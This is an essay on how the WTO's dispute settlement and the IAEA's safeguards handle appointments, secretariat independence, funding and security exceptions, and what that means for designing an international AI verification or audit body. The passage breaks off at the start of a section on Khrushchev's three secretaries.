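# Dispute settlement and staffing in international AI bodies: lessons from the WTO and the IAEA

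## What appeals bodies and secretariats do, and where governments can press on them

An international technical body is an organisation that governments create by treaty to apply agreed rules in a specialised field. The World Trade Organization (WTO), in Geneva, hears complaints that a government's tariffs or regulations break the trade agreements. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), in Vienna, accounts for nuclear material, monitors it and sends inspectors to detect any diversion to weapons, work it calls safeguards. Neither has a police force, so both depend on governments, some of them bitter rivals, accepting findings that go against them. An international body for artificial intelligence (AI) would be in the same position.

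### Who does what

Governments that join an organisation become its member states and vote in it. Under the IAEA's Statute of 1956, all members meet once a year in a General Conference, with one vote each, and a smaller Board of Governors runs the Agency in between. Thirteen of the Board's 35 seats go to states with advanced nuclear technology (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, *Governing dual-use technologies*, 2024), and the General Conference elects the other 22, taking geographical balance into account. The secretariat is the permanent staff and works under the Board. The Board appoints the secretariat's head, the Director General, for four years with the Conference's approval, and the Director General hires the rest of the staff, including inspectors.

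The WTO also has a secretariat under a director-general, but it needs adjudicators as well. WTO members sit together as the Dispute Settlement Body, which supervises every case. A panel, normally three people picked for a single dispute, judges the case first. The treaty created the Appellate Body, a standing group of seven, to hear appeals from panels, with three members on each case.

A government that wants a different result from an appeals body or secretariat can apply pressure at six points: the appointment of decision-makers, the staffing of the secretariat, access to sites and data, the drafting of findings, the adoption of the result, and funding.

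### A trade complaint, from filing to retaliation

On 24 November 2026 Brazil asked the Dispute Settlement Body for a panel on two extra American duties, one of 25 per cent on Brazilian products in general and one of 12.5 per cent that followed an investigation into forced labour. According to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026), the two governments had already held consultations, the required first step, but had not resolved the dispute. The United States objected to the panel, and the meeting moved on to other business.

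That objection does little more than delay the panel. Under the WTO's *Understanding on Rules and Procedures Governing the Settlement of Disputes* (1994), members establish the panel at the next meeting where Brazil's request is on the agenda, unless every member present agrees not to. Lawyers call this reverse consensus. Brazil would have to agree to block its own complaint, so no respondent can stop a panel.

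Appointing the panellists gives the respondent another chance to stall. The secretariat proposes names, which may not include citizens of either country unless both sides agree, and the parties may reject a name only for "compelling reasons". If they still disagree after 20 days, either party can ask the director-general to choose. Disputes over panellists end because of this default rule, meaning a rule that sets what happens when members fail to agree.

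The panel then generally has six months to complete its report. Secretariat staff help it with the legal, historical and procedural aspects of the case, which gives them a role in the drafting. The parties can also influence the report, but only openly. The panel sends them an interim report with its findings, they may ask in writing for a review of precise points, and the final report must discuss their arguments. Neither side may contact the panel privately.

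The Dispute Settlement Body then adopts the panel report within 60 days, again by reverse consensus, unless one of the parties appeals. The parties can also agree to wait. China and Türkiye have asked the other members to delay adopting a panel report on electric vehicles, circulated on 28 July 2026, until 17 December while they look for a settlement. An appeal may raise only points of law, and the Appellate Body has at most 90 days to uphold, modify or reverse the panel's findings. A government that loses gets a reasonable period to change its measure, with 15 months as the guideline. If it does not, the winner may ask for permission to withdraw trade benefits of equal value, and reverse consensus applies to that request as well.

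The 1994 drafters thus removed the single-country veto from nearly every step, but kept it for appointments to the seven-member Appellate Body. WTO members make these appointments by consensus, so any member present can block one by formally objecting, and the text has no default rule if a member keeps objecting. Members also may not consider a panel's report for adoption while an appeal is pending. A losing government can therefore freeze a case by appealing when the Appellate Body has no members to hear it.

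The United States refuses to let WTO members fill the vacancies on the Appellate Body because it says the body created rights and obligations that the WTO agreements do not contain. As a result, nobody is there to hear appeals. On 24 November 2026, a proposal from 132 WTO members to begin the selection failed for the 102nd time.

### An inspection, from access to the Security Council

Nuclear inspectors have to enter a state's territory to do their work, so governments can press on them mainly through access. Under the IAEA's Statute, the Agency designates inspectors "after consultation with" the state concerned, and they then have a right to reach all relevant places, data and people at any time. The state may insist that its officials accompany them, as long as this causes no delay. In practice, a state can also accept or bar individual inspectors, a power that governments have used and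 that inspectors resent.

IAEA inspectors who find a breach report it to the Director General, who must pass the report to the Board. The Board calls on the state to remedy the breach and reports it to all members and to the United Nations Security Council and General Assembly. No single government can veto a Board decision. A simple majority of those voting decides most questions, and the quorum is 24 of the 35 governors, so 18 votes are always enough and 13 can be. But the Statute sets no deadlines like the WTO's. The state must act within "a reasonable time", and the Board judges what that is. The Statute also provides no standing appeals body, though a government that disputes its meaning or application can go to the International Court of Justice.

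The Agency's own penalties are mild. It can suspend assistance, ask for its materials back, or suspend a state's membership rights by a two-thirds vote of the General Conference. Harsher penalties are left to the Security Council, where each of the five permanent members has a veto. Wasil (2024), in *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?*, concludes that enforcement often depends on what individual nations want, especially the superpowers.

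The system has broken down in Iran. Iran has not let inspectors into the nuclear sites that the United States and Israel bombed in June 2025, and its stock of highly enriched uranium remains unaccounted for, as Murphy reported in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (2026). Tehran says it cannot discuss monitoring while it faces military threats, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026).

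### The staff, and who pays them

The IAEA's rules on staff follow, in places word for word, Chapter XV of the UN Charter, which deals with the secretariat. Under Article 100, staff may not "seek or receive instructions from any government" or any other outside authority, and each member state promises not to try to influence them. The UN's commentary on the article describes the independence of these international civil servants as a responsibility that continues after they are hired.

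Under Article 101, the "paramount consideration" in hiring is to secure the highest standards of efficiency, competence and integrity. Recruitment on a wide geographical basis comes second and receives "due regard". Nationality therefore counts when an official applies, although under Article 100 it should make no difference to how the official behaves. Counting it is reasonable, because governments will doubt a secretariat drawn from a handful of countries. But a government that keeps track of how many of its nationals work in the secretariat may well come to think of those posts as its own and put forward people it expects to be loyal. Neither article contains a penalty for a government that puts pressure on officials.

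The IAEA's version adds two requirements that worsen the strain. In hiring, the Director General must also have due regard to "the contributions of members to the Agency", which gives a state that pays more an argument for more posts. The Agency must also keep its permanent staff to a minimum. An organisation that needs rare skills but has few permanent employees is likely to rely on short contracts or seconded staff, whom a government lends and often keeps paying, and who may expect to return to that government afterwards.

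The head of the secretariat is less independent than Article 100 might suggest. The IAEA's Director General may not take instructions from outside the Agency but works under the "control" of its Board, which consists of governments. Eighteen governments voting together on the Board may therefore give the Director General orders, though no single government may do so.

Governments can also apply pressure through budgets, though this works more slowly. The IAEA's budget needs two thirds of the votes cast in both the Board and the General Conference, so a bloc of just over a third can hold it up. A member that stops paying keeps its vote until its arrears equal two years of contributions, so a large contributor can strain the Agency's finances by paying late without losing its vote. The WTO pays the expenses of panellists and Appellate Body members from its common budget so that litigants do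 not pay their judges, but the members collectively control that budget. Pressure can also reach what officials publish. Trade β Blog's *Why is a top trade publication reporting on a months-old WTO meeting?* (2026) describes a secretariat under increasing pressure, including over public information.

### Legitimacy, and three tests of survival

Legitimacy is the belief, among those a body judges, that it has the right to decide even when it decides against them. Nobody can observe this belief directly, and governments say things about it that they do not mean. It is more useful to look at conduct, by checking whether the body can still open cases, send inspectors and finish what it starts, whether the strongest states still take part, and whether the parties that lose still comply.

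A body can pass one test and fail another. In late 2026 the United States was blocking the WTO's appeals stage but still attending meetings, answering Brazil and presenting status reports on how it was carrying out old rulings. One of those rulings was in dispute 184, and the series has now reached 646. The United States was taking part, but its compliance was at best slow. At the IAEA, the Board still meets and the Western powers use it energetically, but the only inspections in Iran in the quarter before the November meeting were at the undamaged Bushehr power plant. The tests need to be read together, because a body can keep every great power taking part by never ruling against one.

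### What an AI body would check

International AI oversight can mean two different jobs. One is verification, in which a body would check whether states keep an agreement. In the versions that Wasil describes, it would monitor advanced AI chips, much as the IAEA tracks uranium, and confirm that their owners use them for safe purposes. It would also look for secret projects that the agreement forbids. The Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust* argues that AI arms control will fail without the means to check commitments.

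An audit body would check a developer's models, safeguards or claims against a standard. For example, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American policy proposal, describes a national scheme in which government agencies would define hazard levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and set required safeguards for each level. Independent examiners stationed inside the companies would check whether the safeguards were in place. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue more generally that governments can constrain the development of the most capable models in ways that outsiders can verify and audit.

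Rules for both jobs are now under discussion. In September 2026 the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI models and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026). On 23 November the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked member states to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). The next day he told the Security Council that this meant common methods to evaluate and verify risks (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). Guterres leaves office at the end of December (allAfrica, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework*, 2026). Under Article 97 of the Charter, the General Assembly appoints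 his successor only on the Security Council's recommendation, so the great powers can block candidates before anyone has drafted a rule.

There are four competing views on how to build a body that would pass the three tests. Supporters of independence want judges and career staff whom no single government can instruct or remove. Supporters of government control want member states to keep the power to correct or halt a body that goes beyond what they agreed to, as the United States says the Appellate Body did. A third group would guarantee the strongest states a role, as the IAEA does with its 13 reserved seats, because a body that those states abandon cannot check them. A fourth group would go ahead without the states that refuse, as some WTO members have done by agreeing to settle appeals among themselves through arbitration.

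## The case for independent judges and career staff

Supporters of independence argue that an international body lasts only if no government can reward or punish the people who make its decisions. They reason that a government that loses a case will look for grounds to reject the ruling, and the strongest is that the judges owed something to the other side. If judges need governments' votes to keep their posts, or inspectors expect to return to jobs in a ministry, the losing government can always make that claim, whether or not anyone gave in to pressure.

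### Hammarskjöld's Oxford lecture

Dag Hammarskjöld, the second Secretary-General of the United Nations, made the classic case for independent international staff in *The International Civil Servant in Law and in Fact* (1961). He delivered it as a lecture at Oxford while the Soviet Union was accusing him of bias in handling the crisis in the Congo.

Hammarskjöld opened with the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev's remark to the American columnist Walter Lippmann that there are neutral countries, but "there are no neutral men". If that was right, Hammarskjöld said, the world was back in 1919. Before then, governments had lent officials to international bureaux for a time. The first plan for the League of Nations, by the British official Maurice Hankey, kept to this pattern, with nine national secretaries, each with a national staff. Eric Drummond, the League's first Secretary-General, instead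 appointed a single staff that served only the League. This worked well enough for the UN's founders to copy the League's staff rule into Article 100 of the Charter almost word for word. They had also seen German and Italian fascists put national loyalty above loyalty to the League, so they wrote the article to bind governments as well as officials.

Hammarskjöld accepted that an official may have sympathies, interests and ideals, and is "not requested to be a neuter". Officials must know their own leanings and keep them from affecting their work, as every judge must. Khrushchev could therefore be right that no one is neutral and still be wrong that officials cannot act impartially. The same applies to nationality, which officials keep. On Hammarskjöld's reading, the Charter asks for wide geographical recruitment so that staff come from many countries, rather than to give each political camp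 its own people inside.

A neutral official may still have to make politically divisive decisions. In July 1960 the Security Council authorised Hammarskjöld to give the Congo military assistance in consultation with its central government. That government then split into rival centres of authority, each backed by different member states, and almost any decision about the UN force would have offended some of them. He thought that this gave him no right to stop work. He tried to rely less on his personal judgment by looking to the Council's decisions, the Charter and established law, consulting national missions in private, and setting up advisory committees of governments with differing positions. An inspector who must say whether an ambiguous site breaks an agreement is in much the same position and could use similar help.

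Hammarskjöld's argument is weakest at the end of the lecture, where he said that if respect for law and truth brings an official into conflict with some interest, the conflict is a sign of neutrality. It may be, but a biased official would run into the same conflicts, so the government on the losing side cannot tell from them whether the official is neutral. Oscar Schachter, the legal adviser who helped him prepare the lecture, recalled that Hammarskjöld took the Soviet criticism as an attack on his personal integrity, and the lecture is partly a defence of it. The modern case for independence is mostly about rules, because governments can inspect the terms of an official's contract but not the official's conscience.

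### Filling the vacancies first

The largest group now making the case for independent judges is the 132 WTO members who want the Appellate Body's vacancies filled. That number has grown slowly from August 2022, when 126 members backed the 57th request to fill them (Raja, 2022, *US continues to block Appellate Body appointments at WTO*).

Their argument is mainly legal. The treaty obliges members to fill vacancies as they arise, so reform talks cannot suspend that duty, and the Appellate Body should keep working in full during them. The argument also concerns independence, because if one government can block appointments until the others change the system to suit it, judges keep their seats only as long as they please that government. When Colombia put this case for the group in November 2026, the United States replied, according to the WTO, that it had listed 56 examples of overreach from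 2000 to 2019 and that the problem had become systemic without anyone acting on it. It added that it could not accept a fully working Appellate Body during reform talks. The United States would also lose its leverage if the seats were filled first.

The European Union backs the 132. In *EU Statements as delivered at the DSB meeting, 24 July 2026* (2026), its delegation said that since 11 December 2019 the WTO has no longer guaranteed access to "binding, two-tier, independent and impartial" dispute settlement, meaning a panel followed by an appeal. The EU is more cautious in its *EU Submission on WTO Reform*, written before the WTO's fourteenth ministerial conference. The submission calls for "fully functioning and effective dispute settlement" so that members of any size have an equal chance to challenge trade practices, but a footnote postpones talks on reforming dispute settlement until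 other reforms have advanced and "the conditions are right". The paper does not cover how to choose or protect judges. It proposes ways to loosen the consensus rule, such as letting a member abstain without blocking a decision and making a veto politically harder, but does not apply them to judicial appointments.

The wider negotiations have the same gap. The WTO (2026) reported that in October 2026 members were working on decision-making, foundational issues, development and a level playing field. They discussed dispute settlement separately, in information sessions. One session covered the option of making panel reports final, with no appeals.

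The 132 members want the law obeyed, but their proposal would keep the consensus rule that allowed one member to empty the Appellate Body. New judges would face the same threat at the next vacancy. David Walker, whom the members appointed to find a compromise in 2019, came closer to a remedy. Under his draft decision, according to Agence Europe's *Reframe role of Appellate Body to ensure its survival*, the selection of a successor would have begun automatically 180 days before a judge's term ended. Members did not adopt the draft, and it would not have guaranteed an appointment, since a government could still have objected at the end of the process.

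### Five rules and how they work

Supporters of independence recommend five rules, and each takes a particular reward or punishment out of governments' hands.

A judge who serves a single long term of, say, nine years does not depend on governments for reappointment. Appellate Body members serve four years and can serve four more only if no WTO member objects, so any government can block a second term for a judge whose rulings it disliked. The drafters of the UN Charter rejected a three-year term for the Secretary-General because it might weaken the holder's independence. Long single terms have two drawbacks. A judge who leaves at 55 will probably want another job, possibly from a government. Governments also have more reason to fight over longer appointments, which could make a veto more likely where appointments need consensus.

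On an expert selection committee, people with professional standing, rather than diplomats, judge the candidates. At the WTO, the Director-General and the chairs of the Dispute Settlement Body and the main councils jointly propose names, and the members then appoint. The chairs are normally ambassadors. The European Union puts candidates for its Court of Justice before a panel of seven, mostly senior judges and lawyers, which gives an opinion on their suitability before governments decide. The opinion does not bind governments, but a government that ignores it does so knowingly. Third World Network, an advocacy group that follows the WTO reform talks, reports an idea that would instead give each government a say over the judges in its own case, by having the parties to a dispute agree on a mechanism for appointing their adjudicators. The group also reports that a person familiar with the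 discussions thought the idea might have come from the United States.

Career contracts make officials less dependent on their governments for their next job. The commission that prepared the UN's rules in 1945 doubted that officials on loan from national administrations, and "dependent upon them for their future", could fully put the international interest first. It also rejected a proposal to require the consent of the candidate's government for each appointment. The sponsor said that governments needed confidence in the staff, but most members thought that a right of consent would invite political pressure. Hammarskjöld did not want to ban seconded staff, who bring diplomatic and technical skills, but he wanted to keep them off assignments where their nationality might embarrass them or the parties. He thought that trouble would begin when short-term officials made up more than about a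 third of the secretariat. This was an experienced administrator's rule of thumb, and he gave no evidence for the exact figure. The limit would be hard to keep in AI, where skills date quickly and a permanent official may fall behind.

Assessed budgets help prevent governments from using their contributions to influence results. Members agree on a total, and a formula, usually based on national income or share of trade, sets what each owes. Under voluntary funding, a government can finance the work it likes and stop after a finding it dislikes. The IAEA funds its regular budget through assessed contributions and also receives voluntary ones, some of them for safeguards. A large contributor can still pay its assessed share late.

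A staff tribunal protects officials against dismissal under pressure. International organisations have immunity from national courts, so without a tribunal, an official dismissed to please a government would have nowhere to sue. The UN needed its tribunal in 1952 and 1953, when American authorities investigated the loyalty of Americans on its staff. In the lecture Hammarskjöld recalled the principle the UN had defended, that dismissing someone merely because a government suspected them would amount to taking instructions from that government. But his predecessor, Trygve Lie, had dismissed Americans who refused to answer a Senate committee's questions. In 1953 the tribunal ruled for eleven of the dismissed officials. The United States objected to paying them compensation, but the International Court of Justice advised in 1954 that the General Assembly had no right to refuse. The officials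 were compensated but stayed out of the UN, as the American government had wanted.

### The judicial trilemma

Jeffrey Dunoff and Mark Pollack raised the most serious theoretical difficulty for this programme in *The Judicial Trilemma* (2017). They argued that the designers of an international court want independence, accountability and transparency, but can have at most two of them in full. Independence is the freedom to decide on the facts and the law. Accountability is to states, and in practice mostly means that governments can refuse to reappoint a judge. Transparency, as they use the term, means that outsiders can identify how each judge voted.

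A government can punish a judge for a vote only if it knows how the judge voted and has some power over the judge's future. Protecting judges' independence therefore requires keeping their votes secret from governments or removing that power.

Judges on the International Court of Justice are accountable, and their votes are identifiable. They serve nine-year terms, may stand for re-election by the General Assembly and the Security Council, and can publish signed opinions. A judge who wants a second term knows that the governments voting on it can look up how he or she ruled on their cases, which threatens the judge's independence even if no government ever mentions those rulings.

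The European Union's Court of Justice combines accountability with independence. The member governments appoint its judges by unanimous agreement to renewable six-year terms. The judges deliberate in secret and issue a single judgment without published dissents, so a government that dislikes a ruling does not know which judges to blame. This secrecy also prevents outsiders from telling whether a judge tends to side with his or her own country.

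Judges at the European Court of Human Rights are independent. Their votes are public, and they may sign separate opinions. Since 2010 they have served a single nine-year term, so governments cannot deny a judge reappointment because of those votes or opinions. Governments have therefore given up their regular check on a judge who, in their view, gets the law badly wrong.

The case for independence still holds despite the trilemma, but if an organisation gives judges long single terms and publishes their individual votes, governments lose the control over judges that they most want to keep. The United States would be unlikely to accept that as an answer to its complaints about the Appellate Body.

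*WTO Rulings and the Veil of Anonymity*, by Pauwelyn and Pelc, undermines one of the three designs. Appellate Body members had renewable terms and could dissent only anonymously, so their independence depended on secrecy. Pauwelyn and Pelc examined a dissent from July 2019 in a case that China had brought against the United States. Only three judges had heard the case. They compared the dissent with profiles of each judge's writing, built from other texts, and concluded with great confidence that the American member was its likely author. A well-resourced government could do the same. The result matters most for courts that publish dissents, since a single collective text gives an analyst much less to compare. Still, a body that relies on anonymity to protect its judges should expect that protection to weaken, which strengthens the argument for single terms.

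Other scholars responded to the article in a symposium the same year. According to the *Introduction to Symposium on Jeffrey L. Dunoff and Mark A. Pollack*, the international lawyer Gleider Hernández argued that focusing on three abstract values draws attention away from the political questions that preoccupy particular courts, such as European integration in Luxembourg or trade liberalisation at the WTO. Hernández (2017) also pointed out that a judge's concern for the court's authority can be hard to separate from concern for his or her own standing among colleagues. Judges who serve a single term still have their standing to consider, so removing governments' hold over them does not free them from all pressure.

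Guim (2017) accepted the trilemma and extended it to national courts, whose designers choose "primarily" two of the three values. His Latin American examples include the dissolution of Ecuador's Supreme Court and purges of courts in Peru and Argentina. These cases also show a weakness in the five rules, because a guaranteed term gives judges little protection if a government can remove the whole court. At the WTO, one member achieved something similar by refusing to agree to new judges.

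Another reply is that governments can hold a court to account without threatening its judges' careers. WTO members can adopt a binding interpretation of the trade agreements by a three-quarters majority, which corrects the law for later cases without affecting the judges' jobs. Members have never used this power, and a government that is nearly alone in its complaint, as the United States is, could not get the votes.

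## The case for control by member governments

Supporters of government control argue that an international body with too much independence loses its members' support. Governments join on limited terms, and when the body's staff or judges go beyond them, the governments that lose out stop paying, stop appointing people or leave. The United States has made this case most fully at the WTO, where it complains about both the secretariat and the Appellate Body's rulings.

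### What the United States wants from the secretariat

In December 2025 the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) told the other WTO members that it saw the secretariat's role as "fundamentally administrative, not substantive". In its view, staff organise the work, while the members monitor compliance and negotiate new rules. USTR accused the secretariat of trying to shape the WTO's agenda, pressing for particular outcomes in negotiations, and judging whether members' measures restrict trade.

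The United States followed in March 2026 with a longer paper containing complaints about transparency, neutrality and oversight. On transparency, it said that staff issue reports without informing the relevant committees, and that members cannot tell whether their contributions pay for research they never approved. On neutrality, it objected that staff assess members' trade policies outside the Trade Policy Review, the regular examination of every member, and use "flawed and pejorative terms" that wrongly impute motives. On oversight, it complained that staff publish communications and build databases that members did not authorise.

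Most of the remedies are mild. The secretariat would report regularly on its activities, including how many of its reports members had approved and how much staff time and travel they required. Staff who speak on panels or post on social media would always state that their views are not those of the WTO. The secretariat would avoid interpreting members' obligations in its public communications. The United States had proposed similar rules in March 2025, when it also asked for an annual list of past, current and planned activities (Kanth, 2025, *WTO: US criticizes Secretariat for lack of transparency, outsourcing work*). According to *U.S. criticizes WTO Secretariat for work undertaken without member input* (Monicken, 2025), the United States had raised such concerns before, but not publicly.

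The United States suggests a much stronger remedy in its March 2026 paper, where it asks members to consider how to end the practice of staff writing reports that assess members' policies "without Members' approval". It does not explain how members would approve a report. They normally decide by consensus, so a government could block a report about itself unless members made an exception.

Requiring consensus before the secretariat can publish would be hard to reconcile with the treaty that founded the WTO. Article VI:4 protects staff from government instructions, as Article 100 of the UN Charter does. The United States can reply that the same article lets the members collectively adopt regulations on the Director-General's powers and the staff's conditions of service. Rules that bind the whole secretariat are different from orders given by one government. But a consensus requirement would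 let a single government stop the staff from publishing without giving them an order.

### The principal-agent problem

Economists and political scientists would recognise the American complaint as a principal-agent problem. A principal gives a job to an agent, who knows more about the work and may have other aims, such as getting a larger budget or promoting a cause. The principal can limit the damage by choosing agents carefully, requiring approval in advance, demanding reports or withholding pay. The American proposals use approval and reports, and American arrears have the same effect as withholding pay, whatever the motive.

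Suppose three governments share a fishing ground and hire an agency to count the catch. None trusts the others' figures, so reliable counts are worth 10 a year to each. Each pays 4 and so gains 6. The agency then starts publishing opinions on fishing subsidies, which embarrass one government and do it harm worth 3 a year. That government still gains 3, so it complains but stays. If the harm grows to 7, it loses 1 a year and does better to leave, and the other two are left with a count that omits a third of the boats. A ban on opinions about subsidies would have kept all three in with little loss.

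Now suppose the agency needs a member's consent to publish anything about that member. Governments that overfish refuse consent, and the remaining counts are worth only 2 to each government. They still cost 4, so all three would be better off closing the agency.

The numbers are invented, but they show where the argument for control is strong. A government can reasonably object to work that nobody asked for, but it can't object to the counting on those grounds, because the arrangement was meant to produce figures that some member would dislike. Each government hired the agency to watch the other two, which makes the agency more like a trustee, whom the parties appoint because none of them may direct the result.

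In practice, members also disagree about which work they asked for. Petter Ølberg, the Norwegian ambassador coordinating the WTO's reform talks in 2025, wrote in a note that many delegations wanted the secretariat to do more technical work, including trade monitoring and analysis, while a few worried about its partiality. The United States says only members should monitor trade measures, but judging by Ølberg's note, many members would like the staff to do it.

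### Others who share the complaint

Paraguay joined the United States in complaining about the WTO secretariat's neutrality at a meeting on 24 September 2025, according to unnamed people familiar with the discussion (Kanth 2025, *Trade: WTO Secretariat compromising its “neutrality” in reform push?*). The critics thought that staff were acting without members' prior consent and supporting powerful members' initiatives. Paraguay repeated the complaint in writing in February 2026 and asked for institutional safeguards (Naidu 2026, *MC14 in Yaoundé*). A small exporter has its own reason to want a neutral secretariat, since it fears that the staff will serve big members, including the United States.

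The South Centre, a think tank of developing countries, had reached a similar view by different reasoning. Its *Informal Note on WTO Reform* (2025) called for reform to cover the secretariat's neutrality, transparency and support for poorer members, and described their omission from the talks as "a significant gap". The secretariat is still not among the four main headings of the current talks, according to Trade β Blog's *Talks rich in ideas, but poor (so far) in prospects of agreement* (2026).

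A recent dispute shows what the two sides disagree about in practice. In March 2026, some 66 governments declared that they would put an agreement on electronic commerce into effect among themselves, because other members had blocked its adoption as a WTO agreement. They asked the WTO's Director-General, Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, to act as depositary, the official who keeps the text and receives ratifications, and she accepted. *WTO: DG accused of legitimising "illegal" JSI E-Commerce Agreement* (Kanth, 2026) quotes the secretariat's defence that nothing in the WTO's founding treaty prevents her from doing so.

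Mohamadieh (2026), in *The unravelling of the WTO's institutional sanctity?*, replied that she had committed the organisation's staff and money to an agreement outside it. At the General Council in October, the United States said that she had no authority to accept, and the European Union said that she did (Trade β Blog, *General Council chair acknowledges WTO reform schedule is 'overloaded'*, 2026). The EU and the secretariat think officials may do what the treaty does not forbid, at least when members ask, while their critics think officials may do only what the treaty or the whole membership allows. An AI body would face this question often, because its staff would encounter techniques that no drafter had foreseen, and the narrower rule would require them to seek governments' approval each time.

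Member governments' control can also expand. Trade β Blog noted that in October 2026 the United States cautioned against any future report summarising members' views at informal meetings on dispute settlement. The summary in question came from the chair of the Dispute Settlement Body, a post filled from the members' own delegations.

### Who judges a security claim

The American papers also make a claim that matters more for AI than their points about press releases. The main agreement on trade in goods allows a member to take "any action which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests, if the action relates to nuclear materials or to arms and military supplies, or is taken "in time of war or other emergency in international relations". The United States says that each government decides for itself whether these conditions are met. What counts as a security interest,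 and whether it is essential, are "subjective assessments that only a Member may make", in USTR's words.

USTR does not name the recent panels it objects to, but their rulings are well known. In 2019 a panel ruled on Ukraine's complaint about Russian limits on goods crossing Russia. It held that a government has wide discretion over its security interests, but that a panel may check whether an emergency exists. The panel found that one did, and Russia won. In December 2022 panels ruled on American steel and aluminium tariffs, and on an American rule requiring goods from Hong Kong to be labelled as originating in China. The United States lost because the panels found no emergency of the required gravity. It then blocked the rulings by appealing to the Appellate Body, which had no members.

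The United States argues that such litigation is futile, because no ruling will persuade a government to drop a measure that it thinks its security requires. This is probably right for great powers but less convincing for smaller states. The Russian case also shows that a government can gain from review, since Moscow won a finding in its favour. If a government alone decides when the exception applies, it can use the exception to justify almost anything. In April 2025 the United States defended its tariffs on most of its trading partners partly on national and economic security grounds (Kanth 2025, *Trade: US brushes aside sharp concerns over its reciprocal tariffs at WTO*).

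The March 2026 paper proposes that members settle the matter with a binding interpretation. Under this interpretation, an adjudicator would not review a government's security claim, and would only note in the report that the government had made it. China and the African Group want tighter control of security exceptions, according to Naidu, while Britain wants a solution that satisfies everyone. An interpretation needs a three-quarters majority, so 42 of the 166 members can defeat one by withholding their votes. The African Group has more than 40 members at the WTO, so it and China could together defeat the proposal.

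AI inspections would raise national security objections immediately. At a meeting of the WTO's Goods Council, China asked whether the United States, Japan and the Netherlands had an agreement to restrict chip exports and, if so, whether they should notify the WTO of it. The United States answered that the council was the wrong place to discuss national security, according to WTTL's *US and China clash over national security exception at goods council meeting*. An AI inspector would want much more than notice of an agreement. The inspector would want to count the chips, enter data centres that may also run military or intelligence work, and see tests of what a model can do in cyberattacks. In a trade dispute, a government usually raises security as a defence after another has brought a case, but in AI it could make the same claim to keep inspectors out before they had seen anything.

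USTR also argues that economic security talks should stay out of the WTO because they involve sensitive information and need "trust, confidentiality, and shared interests", which an organisation of 166 members lacks. The concern about secrets is serious, because an inspector who copies a model's parameters has in effect taken the model. But governments set up verification because they do not trust each other, so making trust a condition for sharing information would limit verification to governments that have little need for it.

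### Control through unpaid dues

In March 2025, two days after Washington filed its complaint about the secretariat, Reuters reported that the United States had paused its contributions to the WTO. The United States owed 22.7 million Swiss francs at the end of 2024, about 11 per cent of a year's budget, according to Reuters' *US pauses financial contributions to World Trade Organization*. These arrears put it in the mildest of three penalty categories, which bars a member's representatives from chairing WTO bodies.

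By the spring of 2026 the United States was back in arrears, with at least one year's dues unpaid, and 28 other members were also under penalties. It was unclear when or whether Washington would pay. The WTO secretariat planned to cut its 2026 spending from 204.9 million francs to 183.4 million. It proposed to reduce short-term staff by the equivalent of 39 full-time posts and freeze the hiring of fixed-term staff, according to Reuters' *WTO plans 10% budget cut as US falls back into arrears* (May 2026).

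There is little evidence that Washington withheld the money to discipline the secretariat. Reuters linked the 2025 pause to general cuts in government spending, and its report did not mention the complaints about staff. The pressure also did not make the Director-General more cautious, since she agreed to act as depositary while the United States was behind on its dues.

The Trump administration demanded sweeping reforms at the United Nations in exchange for continued support, according to Amiri and Lee (2026), in *US plans to pay $850 million of the $5 billion it owes*. In September 2026 the United States paid $725 million, as Reuters' *US pays $725 million to UN* (2026) reported, slightly less than one year's American share of the regular budget. It still owed $4.26 billion at the end of that month, according to Legis1's *US Arrears to the UN Reach $4.26 Billion Amid Funding Cuts* (2026),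 which summarises a report by Congress's research service. Some of that debt has little to do with leverage, because Congress capped the American share of peacekeeping costs at 25 per cent in 1994, the UN charges 26.15 per cent, and the difference accumulates.

Withholding money is a blunt way to correct a particular fault. The WTO's cuts fall on short-term staff, whether or not they had any part in the reports the US government objected to. The cuts also affect every member that uses the secretariat. An AI body that relied on short contracts to keep its skills current would be more exposed to such cuts than the WTO, because those posts are the easiest to eliminate.

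### What a verification body could do under these rules

Neither American paper mentions AI or inspections, but their principles imply fairly clearly what a verification body could do. On a strict reading, it could collect governments' declarations of their chips and data centres and record who had failed to file. It could not assess whether a declaration was true without the members' approval, which under consensus includes the approval of the government that made it. A secretariat under that rule could not usefully inspect anyone, because inspecting a state means comparing what it does with what it promised.

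The United States' own evidence counts against leaving this job to members. USTR says that years of diligent monitoring in WTO committees had "no discernible impact" on some members' lack of transparency. As of late 2025, 113 of the 166 members had not filed that year's required subsidy report. The March 2026 paper cites a secretariat compilation to show how poorly members have reported since the WTO began. Even this administrative work produced a judgment on governments, and the United States found it useful.

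The papers can also be read more generously. The United States objects to assessments made outside the Trade Policy Review, which implies that it can accept those made inside it. Members agreed to that procedure in advance, and it covers all of them. A treaty could treat inspections the same way by listing what inspectors measure, how often and against which standard, and by stating that their reports need no further approval. Governments would then exercise control by writing and revising the mandate, but could not block reports that embarrassed them.

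Under such a treaty, inspectors could count chips, compare the total with the declared number and report any discrepancy to the member governments, which would decide whether it was a breach. The IAEA divides the work similarly between its inspectors and its Board, where the United States has been willing to rely on inspectors' reports to press Iran. Unless the treaty allowed it, the staff could not comment on national AI policy, publish research that nobody had commissioned or investigate an undeclared site. The last restriction would be a serious drawback, since a government that wanted to cheat would be unlikely to do so at a declared site.

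Under the generous reading, a government could still refuse inspections on security grounds. If each government alone decides what its security requires, inspectors turned away from a data centre could only record the refusal and the grounds given. Other governments could respond by no longer keeping their own side of the agreement, but that threat would be too drastic to be believable for a minor breach.

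## The case for giving the strongest states a guaranteed role

When a great power turns inspectors away on security grounds, it often suspects that a rival controls them. Supporters of a guaranteed role think no hiring rule will remove that suspicion, so they would give each major power a fixed say in the body's decisions and let it check the facts with its own people and equipment.

### Khrushchev's three secretaries

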